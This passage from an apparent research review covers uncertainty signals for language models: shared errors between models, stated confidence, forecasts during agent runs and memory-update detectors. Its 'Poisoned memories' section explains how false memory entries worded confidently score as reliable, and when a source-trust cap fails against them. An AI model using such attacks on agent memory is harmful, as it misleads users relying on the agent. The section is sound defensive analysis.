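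### Certifying shared errors without an answer key

The audits described so far needed correct answers to find shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues could certify some shared errors without correct answers by using pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. They tested 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, inference and film reviews.

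A model that accepts a false claim has either accepted both claims in the pair (event A) or accepted the false one and rejected the true one, which the paper calls a flip (event F). For two models, the false-agreement rate therefore has four parts:

P(both accept the false claim) = P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

Only the first part, the rate at which both models accept both claims, can be measured without labels. The paper calls this rate the consistency floor. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim, so false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, and an auditor can't tell from the verdicts alone that the claim both models accept is the false one.

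The floor looked impressive at first. For the models' text outputs, it caught 71% to 98% of false agreement on the four datasets where the researchers could form pairs. But the models tended to say yes to almost anything, and a model that accepts every claim contradicts itself constantly. After the researchers raised the bar for acceptance to remove this bias, the floor caught 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were then false, and the floor could certify that at least 2% to 11% were. (These are medians over pairs of models.)

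The floor is less useful for more consistent models because their mistakes are mostly flips, so a low floor doesn't mean that two models share few errors. The method also depends on well-formed pairs. If careless generation produces a pair in which both claims are true, the method will count two correct models as sharing an error.

### Internal probes and different model families

A model's internal activity might reveal errors that its answers don't. Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). They then compared false agreement between two probes with false agreement between two models' text outputs, after setting the outputs to accept claims as often as the probes did.

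False agreement fell from 13.3% of false claims with text outputs to 9.1% with one type of probe. The part of this rate expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes therefore shared fewer errors because they made fewer, and their errors were no more independent. The comparison also favours the probes because the researchers had trained them on labelled claims, while the text outputs had no such training. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

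Choosing a checker from a different family of models, as is usually advised, lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the other. False agreement barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. Correlation accounted for 3.7 percentage points of false agreement with the first type, so reducing the correlation by a little over a quarter lowers false agreement by about one point, which a slightly less accurate checker can cancel.

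Two of the five families in the data contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and across families. With the first type, the gain of about one point remained, but it disappeared among models of similar size. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than it did between within-family and cross-family pairs.

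In Kohli's panel, models from different families also made correlated errors. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93.

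Gorbett and Jana drew a more hopeful conclusion about diversity, since some of their best MMLU results came from models of similar size in different families. But in their table, for the two smallest Llama and Qwen models, a larger model from the same family was a better verifier on MMLU than a larger model from the other family. Llama-8B found Llama-1B's errors with an AUROC of 0.817, against 0.786 for Qwen-7B, even though Qwen-7B was more accurate. These are only a few comparisons, but they don't support choosing a verifier by its model family.

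Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. A detector trained on both models' activations reached an AUROC of 0.82 with the first type of probe. It did just as well with one model's activations alone, and its AUROC fell to 0.64 on datasets it hadn't seen. A simpler score, which measures how close the less confident probe was to rejecting the claim, reached 0.77 with the second type of probe and needed no further labels. So when two models share an error, one of their probes is often unsure. The study used fixed claims and one-word verdicts with reasoning switched off, so it may understate how often a model misses errors in another model's text.

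### Why disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement

Two findings from these audits seem opposed but can both be true of the same pair of models. Gorbett and Jana show that a second model can expose errors that the first model's own confidence does not reveal. Kim, Kohli and Chen show that models are wrong together so often that their agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

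Suppose an assistant is wrong on 20% of questions. A second model gives the same answer on 90% of the questions the assistant gets right, and repeats the assistant's wrong answers at a rate that varies.

| Share of wrong answers the second model repeats | Error rate when the models agree | Error rate when they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 40% | 10% | 60% |
| 60% | 14% | 50% |

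Shared errors mainly weaken the evidence from agreement. An answer that both models agree on is ten times as likely to be wrong in the last row as in the first. Shared errors also reduce the share of errors that disagreement catches, from 95% to 40%, but an answer that the second model disputes is still wrong half the time, nearly as often as before. The last row roughly matches Gorbett and colleagues' probes, where disagreement failed to expose about 60% of the better probe's errors.

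The assistant therefore has good reason to escalate a question to a person when models disagree about it. Agreement justifies lowering the estimated risk, but only by an amount measured for those two models on that kind of question. That measurement is still needed when the models come from different providers or have a low pairwise correlation.

Measuring how often a second model repeats the assistant's errors takes more labelled questions as models improve. If the assistant errs on 20% of questions and the second model repeats 60% of those errors, it takes about 170 labelled questions to find 20 shared errors. If the assistant errs on only 2%, it takes about 1,700. These figures assume that the models answer separately, because models that see each other's answers can share errors they wouldn't have made alone.

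## Studies of self-reported confidence in answers and agent runs

A model can report its confidence after a single answer, so this signal takes less compute than disagreement. It could also flag an error that the model repeats in every sample, which self-consistency can't detect. Designers obtain self-reported confidence in three main ways.

### Asking, P(True) and token probabilities

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it to follow its answer with a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be right. This method can be used even when the company that runs the model hides the model's internal probabilities.

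In the P(True) method, the designer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True", regardless of which word it then writes. If "True" gets 0.66, "False" gets 0.22 and other tokens get the rest, dividing the score by the total for "True" and "False" gives a rescaled score of 0.66/0.88 = 0.75.

The designer can also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens. These measure how likely the model was to write those words, which isn't quite the same as how likely the answer is to be right.

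*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used P(True). Lin and colleagues summarise it as finding that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompts, but that training on human ratings could make their reports overconfident. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on human ratings were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when a designer read it from their probabilities.

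When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes one, so it gives the answer's tokens a probability of almost 1. This makes token probabilities harder to use as a measure of confidence. Damani and colleagues measured the effect on a model that got 63% of its questions right. Its average token probability had an expected calibration error of 0.36, about the same as if it had scored every answer at 99%. The small differences between scores still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

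Asking a model for a yes-or-no verdict on its own answer is less informative than asking for a probability. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a Gemma model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. If a model with those rates were wrong 30% of the time, 87% of the answers it rejected would be wrong, but so would 23% of those it confirmed. The Gemma model's stated confidence (AUROC 0.74) and token probabilities (0.76) ranked its answers about equally well.

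### Three signals on 50 questions

Ding compared self-consistency, stated confidence and P(True) on the same 50 GPQA science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Ding averaged ten self-ratings to get the stated confidence and measured P(True) on the model's most common answer.

| Signal | Questions scored | Rank correlation with being right (95% interval) | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
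| Self-consistency | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.39 |
| Average of ranks | 50 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.13 |

The data don't support ranking the signals, although self-consistency comes first in the table. The intervals overlap almost completely, and two of them include zero. If each signal were tested on its own set of questions, a gap between 0.31 and 0.21 would need roughly 700 questions per set to reach statistical significance. Scoring both signals on the same questions might reduce that number, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions.

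Missing confidence scores are a separate problem. Ding's program couldn't extract a stated confidence from the model's output on 11 of the 50 questions. Stated confidence had the best risk–coverage curve of the three signals, but it was evaluated only on the remaining 39 questions, which were easier, while the other two signals were evaluated on all 50. On AIME, the mathematics competition, the program extracted a confidence for only 3 of 50 questions. A live system has to handle answers without a score, so any evaluation should report the share of missing scores.

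GPT-4.1 mini isn't a reasoning model, so the comparison leaves open how well newer models do.

### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models seem to give more informative confidence estimates than other models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the other models. The other chat models also tended to round: 91% of their estimates were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Models were still overconfident on some tasks, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test.

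For a broader test, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote *ConfidenceBench*, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

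A model that gets most questions right can easily beat that baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have given it a score of 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was 0.040 better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, which is 0.103 better than stating 70.5% on every question would have scored. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right from wrong answers more sharply than Gemini's, although their Brier scores are almost equal. The mix of questions may also have improved everyone's scores, since recognizing an unanswerable question is easier than noticing a slip in one's own arithmetic.

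A good score on one test doesn't mean a model will score well on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested several companies' best models on reading charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, stating 97.8% confidence on average but answering 84.3% of questions correctly. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3% and answering 97.1% correctly. Applying the same correction to both models' stated confidence would make it less accurate for one of them.

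There is evidence that a reasoning model's internal activity predicts whether its answer is right better than its stated confidence does. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a linear probe to predict correctness from a model's internal activity at the point where its answer begins. The probe beat stated confidence in all 24 comparisons, which covered two model families, four sets of factual questions and three measures. Its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower. The paper also cites a finding by Kumaran (2026) that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This suggests that stated confidence mostly reflects a decision to commit to an answer. Many designers can't use a probe, though, because it needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

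### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Most reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores stated confidence, and it gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtract a squared-error penalty from it:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

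Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

E = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The bracket equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the whole expression simplifies to

E = p² − (q − p)²

Any gap between the stated confidence q and the true probability p that the answer is right lowers the expected reward, so the model does best by stating p. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 when it states 70% and 0.43 when it states 95%.

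Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only the penalty, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get the maximum reward of zero. The choice of penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the zero a model would get for a deliberately wrong answer.

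Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two articles. They had removed one or both articles from some questions so that the model would face cases it couldn't answer reliably. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
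| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With squared-error penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones (its AUROC was at chance). Its calibration error matched the model's error rate on both sets of questions, as it would if the model stated nearly 100% every time. The squared-error penalty brought the calibration error on HotpotQA close to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets the calibration error was still 0.21, so a designer couldn't treat the stated percentages there as the probability of a correct answer.

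The new reward improved calibration more than ranking. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 that token probabilities achieved on the same questions without the new reward, but it did better on the other datasets (0.68 against 0.60). When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, a separate classifier ranked answers better than the model's own confidence on mathematics questions (0.78 against 0.67) but worse elsewhere.

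Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trained a model to state its confidence and found that it reported low confidence on most of its remaining errors. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of rewards.

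### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

An agent is a model that acts in a loop, for example by searching, opening files or running programs, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and any failed step makes the whole run fail. If failures are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If failures always coincide, all ten steps fail in the same 5% of runs, and the other 95% succeed. If no two failures fall in the same run, a different 5% of runs fails at each step, and 50% succeed.

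An agent that states 95% at every step is perfectly calibrated about its steps in all three cases. The step scores alone therefore can't give the reliability of the run. Multiplication is valid only with conditional probabilities, as Lin and colleagues explain. If λₜ is the probability that step t fails given that every earlier step succeeded, then

P(run succeeds) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T)

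This equation holds no matter how the failures are related, but estimating the later λₜ takes many runs because few runs get that far without an error.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining plan computed by a built-in planner. For an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get through them without an error, but 62% did. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Multiplying underestimated the share of error-free runs because failures tended to cluster in the same runs.

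Overconfident step scores push the product the other way, often much further. If an agent states 95% confidence in steps that succeed 80% of the time, the product after four steps is 81%, but the true success rate is 41% if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues tested this with chains of four unrelated questions, and calibration errors grew from 0.16–0.20 on single questions to 0.36–0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence accounted for an error of 0.468, and dependence had an effect about a tenth as large. For a designer who multiplies step scores, calibrating the steps is therefore the first priority, though it isn't enough on its own.

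### Forecasts made during the run

A designer can avoid multiplication by asking the agent, at each step, how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues call these moments checkpoints. Their metric, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), pairs each forecast with the final outcome of its run and computes the ordinary ECE over all the pairs. It requires only a record of whether each run succeeded, not labels for individual steps. Because it pools early and late checkpoints, opposite errors can cancel out. In an invented example, an agent forecasts 60% at each of two checkpoints, steps 1 and 6. Of its 100 runs, 70 succeed, 50 of them before step 6. The other 50 runs reach step 6, and 20 of those succeed. The forecast is therefore 10 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 6. But 90 of the 150 pooled checkpoints belong to successful runs, which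 matches the 60% forecast, so TC-ECE is zero.

Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap, the average forecast at a given step minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step. They tested four combinations of model and task. The agent had up to six steps to search for articles and answer a question on HotpotQA, and up to 50 steps on ALFWorld.

| Agent | Task | Runs | Success rate | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) | Which ranked runs better? |
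| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 300 | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 | no clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 300 | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 | stated forecast |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 512 | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 | step number |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 416 | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 | step number |

Every agent was far too confident late in its runs, although two of the four had started out underconfident. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints, but the other three agents show the same pattern. The late overconfidence is probably partly because easy runs finish early. On ALFWorld, runs on the easiest type of chore averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 is therefore probably failing, and its forecast of success should fall as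 the steps go by.

Pooling the steps hid this drift. The Qwen agent's TC-ECE of 0.125 on HotpotQA averages a forecast 17 points too low at step 1 with one 32 points too high at step 6. Relabelling the agent's forecasts to match past success rates cut TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. A monitor using the relabelled forecasts would still be badly wrong late in the run, when stopping it matters most.

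The last column of the table compares the agent's forecast with a logistic regression, fitted to other runs, that predicts the probability of success from the current step number alone. On ALFWorld, this baseline ranked runs much better than the agents did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama. Llama's score is well below chance, so its more confident runs were more likely to fail.

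For the Qwen agent on HotpotQA, the forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step number did (0.591 against 0.562) but gave less accurate probabilities. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Two-thirds of those runs took exactly three steps, so the step number could do little to distinguish them. Gemini's runs were even shorter, and the step number ranked them no better than chance (0.495). The forecast ranked them clearly better, but its probabilities were worse than the step number's, with a TC-ECE of 0.248.

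A fair baseline can't use a run's total length, which isn't known until the run ends. On HotpotQA, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that hit the six-step limit. Adding total length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but the gain came from information about the outcome that isn't available during the run.

Confidence in single actions didn't reveal the first mistake either. On ALFWorld, the first error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both agents stated about 85% confidence in the wrong action. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent undid the damage, meaning the remaining plan returned to its earlier length, yet at most 10% of them succeeded. Averaged over all steps, however, the agents' confidence in single actions was too low, while their forecasts for the run became too high, so a designer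 has to check the two separately.

The long runs in this study come from fairly small models and a single simulated environment. Sánchez offers some evidence on stronger agents, which answered financial questions from a folder of documents. Adding irrelevant documents lowered the accuracy of all six agents by 4 to 18 percentage points. Sánchez reports that the agents stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Some of Sánchez's other conclusions changed with the method of grading answers, so the accuracy figures are approximate.

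### When confidence adds to disagreement

Self-consistency takes only a few values, so many answers tie. Stated confidence can rank the tied answers, as long as it varies and has some relation to correctness.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* measured the benefit of combining self-consistency with stated confidence on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. The combined score is a plain average of self-consistency and the mean confidence stated in the samples that gave the majority answer. If two samples both answer 5 mg, with stated confidence of 90% and 80%, the combined score is (1 + 0.85)/2 = 0.925. The table shows average AUROC.

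| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Self-consistency, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

On average, combining stated confidence with self-consistency over two samples beat using either signal alone over eight, which greatly reduces the computation needed when each sample involves a long chain of reasoning. Going from two samples to eight raised the combined score by another 0.04 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere. In law, however, stated confidence was weak (0.594 with eight samples), and the two-sample combination scored slightly lower than eight-sample self-consistency.

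*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that it reported about 99% confidence on average, with an AUROC of 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on school mathematics. Because such a score barely varies, averaging it with self-consistency leaves the ranking of answers almost unchanged. Agreement among five samples did separate right from wrong answers, and scored 0.19 higher on trivia and 0.11 higher on mathematics than the best of the signals that take less compute.

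A signal that predicts correct answers in one setting may also predict wrong ones in another. Althoubi found that when the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ran with reasoning off, answers with a higher token probability were more likely to be right, but with reasoning on they were less likely to be right. A combined score fitted in one mode and used in the other would therefore include this signal with the wrong sign.

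Better ranking also doesn't necessarily improve the final answers. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. Damani and colleagues found that weighting votes by stated confidence improved accuracy across seven datasets. Their model was trained to state calibrated confidence and Althoubi's were not, which may explain the different results.

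### When both signals fail

Disagreement and confidence both fail when the wrong answer is fixed before the model produces either one. This can happen within a single long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models against the web. When a model began an invented claim, its uncertainty about the next token rose sharply, then fell by half within one token. The invented claim was now part of the text the model was continuing, and later claims built on it.

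Chakrabarti then computed semantic entropy for the unsupported claims. In models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that started a run. The claims that followed another were also almost four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). Both signals are therefore most useful at the first unsupported claim, and a check that runs only at the end of a long answer may come too late. The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it shows that the signal weakens but not how often supported claims would also be flagged.

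A false fact in the model's input, such as the outdated weight in the apixaban case, can make the answer wrong from the start. Even a well-calibrated model should then state high confidence in that answer, because most recorded weights are roughly right.

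## Experiments on changes to stored knowledge

Components can agree on an outdated fact and state it with high confidence, so designers have also treated changes to the memory as a possible warning. But a large change can correct an old mistake, record a real change in the world or introduce an error. If nothing changes, the memory may be accurate or outdated.

Suppose a clinic's new weight readings put 50 patients on the opposite side of 60 kg from their stored weights, and the assistant overwrites the records. Forty of the new readings are right, so the stored weights were wrong for those patients, and 80% of the earlier dosage answers that depended on the 50 stored weights are suspect. The other 10 readings are wrong, so the risk for the next answers is 20%. If a faulty scale had made 40 of the 50 readings wrong, the two figures would swap, but the changes would look the same in the log.

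### Surprise and the size of an update

Designers often measure surprise in bits, as S = −log₂ p. The assistant had given a 5% chance that the woman's weight was in the range that includes the nurse's reading of 58 kg, so the reading's surprise is 4.3 bits.

Surprise doesn't determine how far the stored belief should move, because that also depends on how reliable the reading is. If scales put patients on the correct side of the line with probability r, Bayes' rule gives

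P(60 kg or less, given the reading) = 0.05r / (0.05r + 0.95(1 − r))

| Reading | Reliability r | Surprise | Belief before | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, from a useless scale | 0.50 | 4.3 bits | 5% | 5% |
| First, from a fair scale | 0.90 | 4.3 bits | 5% | 32% |
| First, from a good scale | 0.99 | 4.3 bits | 5% | 84% |
| Second, from another fair scale | 0.90 | 1.6 bits | 32% | 81% |

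In the last row, a second fair scale confirms the first scale's reading. The second reading is much less surprising than the first, but it moves the belief by 49 percentage points instead of 27. Surprise and update size are therefore separate signals that can rank the same two updates in opposite orders.

Language models don't follow Bayes' rule closely. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models overreacted to new data compared with a rational Bayesian agent. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates shrank over long interactions and drifted away from Bayesian updates. So a large change in a model's stated belief may reflect strong evidence or only how the model handles the task.

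### When belief updating helps

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents Nous, a memory system that explicitly follows Bayes' rule. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as someone's employer, Nous stores a probability for every candidate value. It logs each update with a surprise score, calculated from the probability Nous gave the new value before the update.

Singh first tested Nous with 385 questions about three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people. Replacing the Bayesian update with a rule that keeps the newest value did not make the answers worse. The average score from a model that judged the answers was 72.5 with the newest-value rule and 69.6 with the Bayesian update, while scores on a stricter measure based on word overlap were 36.3 and 36.8, respectively. Listing every value mentioned for an attribute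 helped more than the belief updates did.

One reason is that people in ordinary conversations rarely make conflicting claims of differing reliability. Another is that Nous gave every claim the same reliability, 0.99. At that level, one mention makes a value the leading belief if its probability was already above about 1%, so the Bayesian update mostly picks the newest value anyway.

Singh then had a language model estimate the reliability of each claim from its wording, with low scores for hedges such as "I think" and high scores for words such as "confirmed". The test used 60 invented scenarios of five kinds. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each method gave the current value.

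| Scenario | Newest value | Model reading every statement | Most frequent value | Bayesian, with reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable value, false claims mixed in | 42 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflicting claims of differing reliability | 25 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Clean change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| True claims hedged, false ones confident | 42 | 17 | 50 | 0 |

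On the first four kinds of scenario, the Bayesian method averaged 100, compared with 67 for taking the newest value and 90 for a model that read everything. Singh had made confident wording a sign of truth in those scenarios, so the perfect score shows only that the method works when the reliability scores are good. In the fifth kind, confident wording was a sign of falsehood, and the Bayesian method was always wrong.

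### Poisoned memories

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false entries in an agent's memory, and these can be worded confidently. Singh's false claim about a software project's database scored 0.96 for reliability when worded as confirmed and verified, compared with 0.25 for hedged wording. Singh wrote both the attack and the scoring method, so the result shows that a false claim can score highly, but not how often attackers would achieve this.

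Singh's remedy caps trust by source:

reliability = min(trust in the source, reliability suggested by the wording)

If web pages have a cap of 0.2, a false claim from a web page gets 0.2 however confident it sounds. In a simulation, four trusted observations established a value, and an attacker then added up to 50 false ones from a source capped at 0.2. With the cap, the false value never replaced the established one. Under the newest-value rule it did so after one false entry, and under a majority rule it had done so by the tenth.

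The arithmetic explains why the defence works and where it fails. With two candidate values, each report multiplies the odds of the value it reports by r/(1 − r), where r is the report's reliability. At a reliability of 0.2 this factor is 1/4, so each false report lowers the odds of the false value. At 0.5 a report has no effect, and above 0.5 enough false reports will outweigh the true ones. If the four trusted reports each have a reliability of 0.9, they give the true value odds of 6,561 to 1, and 22 false reports at 0.6 are enough to overturn them. Singh found that the defence held up to a cap of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. With more candidate values, the break-even point in this formula falls to 1 divided by their number. With six candidates it is about 0.17, so enough false reports capped at 0.2 would succeed.

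The cap also blocks true corrections from sources with low trust. When Singh sent correct information through a source capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If a trusted tool repeats the attacker's claim, the claim is given the tool's trust level and the attack succeeds every time. To prevent that, the system would have to trace each claim back through every tool that handled it to its original source. Singh simulated this tracing but didn't build it, and set the sources' trust levels by hand.

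*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also treats checks on the source and authorisation of new entries as the central question. Storing less reduces exposure to poisoning. In tests of 11 models, *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) let agents store a growing share of what they saw. The agents' usefulness rose and then levelled off, while the success rate of poisoning stayed low at first and then climbed sharply. Comparing new entries with old ones can't catch all poisoning, because a false claim contradicts nothing in memory if there is no record of its subject.

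### Success counters as change detectors

Many agents save the result of a long chain of reasoning and reuse it. A saved answer doesn't trigger an update when it becomes outdated, so the system has to detect from the results that the answer no longer works. Agents often count an answer's successes and failures to decide how long to keep using it. ExpeL, for example, gives a new memory a score of 2, adds or subtracts 1 with each vote, and deletes the memory when its score reaches 0.

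Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, show that such counters are change detectors, usually badly tuned ones. Take a counter S that rises after a failure, falls after a success and never drops below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + score of the latest result)

The system retires the memory when S reaches a threshold. This is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which factories use to detect when a process has drifted.

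Suppose a memory fails 5% of the time while its facts are current and 25% of the time after one of them changes. If each failure adds 1 to the memory's counter and each success subtracts 1, the stale memory's counter still falls by an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 per use, so only a chance run of failures will retire it.

Weighting each result by how strongly it indicates staleness gives better scores. A stale memory is 0.25/0.05 = 5 times as likely as a healthy one to produce a failure, and 0.75/0.95 = 0.79 times as likely to produce a success. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.61 and −0.24, so one failure should weigh about as much as seven successes.

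| Score for a failure and a success | Average change per use, healthy memory | Average change per use, stale memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 and −1 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| +7 and −1 | −0.60 | +1.00 |

With a threshold that falsely retires a healthy memory about once in 160,000 uses, the second rule detects the change within an average of 41 uses in the worst case, 5.7 times faster than equal scores. ExpeL's counter is even worse than equal scores because it has no upper limit, so a memory's score can keep rising while the memory is healthy. Even if the score is still at its starting value of 2 when the memory begins to fail 25% of the time, there is an 89% chance that the score never reaches zero.

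In one experiment, researchers edited facts in a knowledge base while five small open models answered questions that each needed two to four facts. An exact checker verified a random 10% of the answers. Counters modeled on ExpeL and a similar system, ACE, gave 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the researchers' own method did with the same information. For Qwen3-8B, the counters gave 967 and 946 stale answers per 10,000 questions, compared with 72 for the researchers' method. On programming tasks, the counters gave 35 to 73 times as many.

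Part of that gap arises because the researchers' method also puts each memory through a trial period before the system relies on it. A separate test measured detection alone by applying every rule to the same 156 stale memories. At the end, about half of them were still in use under the counters, compared with 2% under the likelihood-ratio rule.

These results don't confirm the seven-to-one weight, because most of the edits broke memories almost completely. Stale memories failed 75% to 90% of the time on average, and on four of the five models the best fixed weight for a failure was lower than the weight for a success. Among 217 memories that had gone only partly stale, the best weight for a failure was between 5 and 7, as the theory predicts, but scoring failures and successes equally was only 1.2 to 1.5 times slower.

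Retiring stale memories doesn't always improve accuracy either. On real changes to Wikidata, which altered about 3% of a memory's answers in a typical year, the counters returned three times as many stale answers as a version of the researchers' method but were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall. A memory that is mostly right can still be more accurate than a small model that works everything out again. All these rules need verified results, so a system without a checker can't use them.

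### Old values that survive an update

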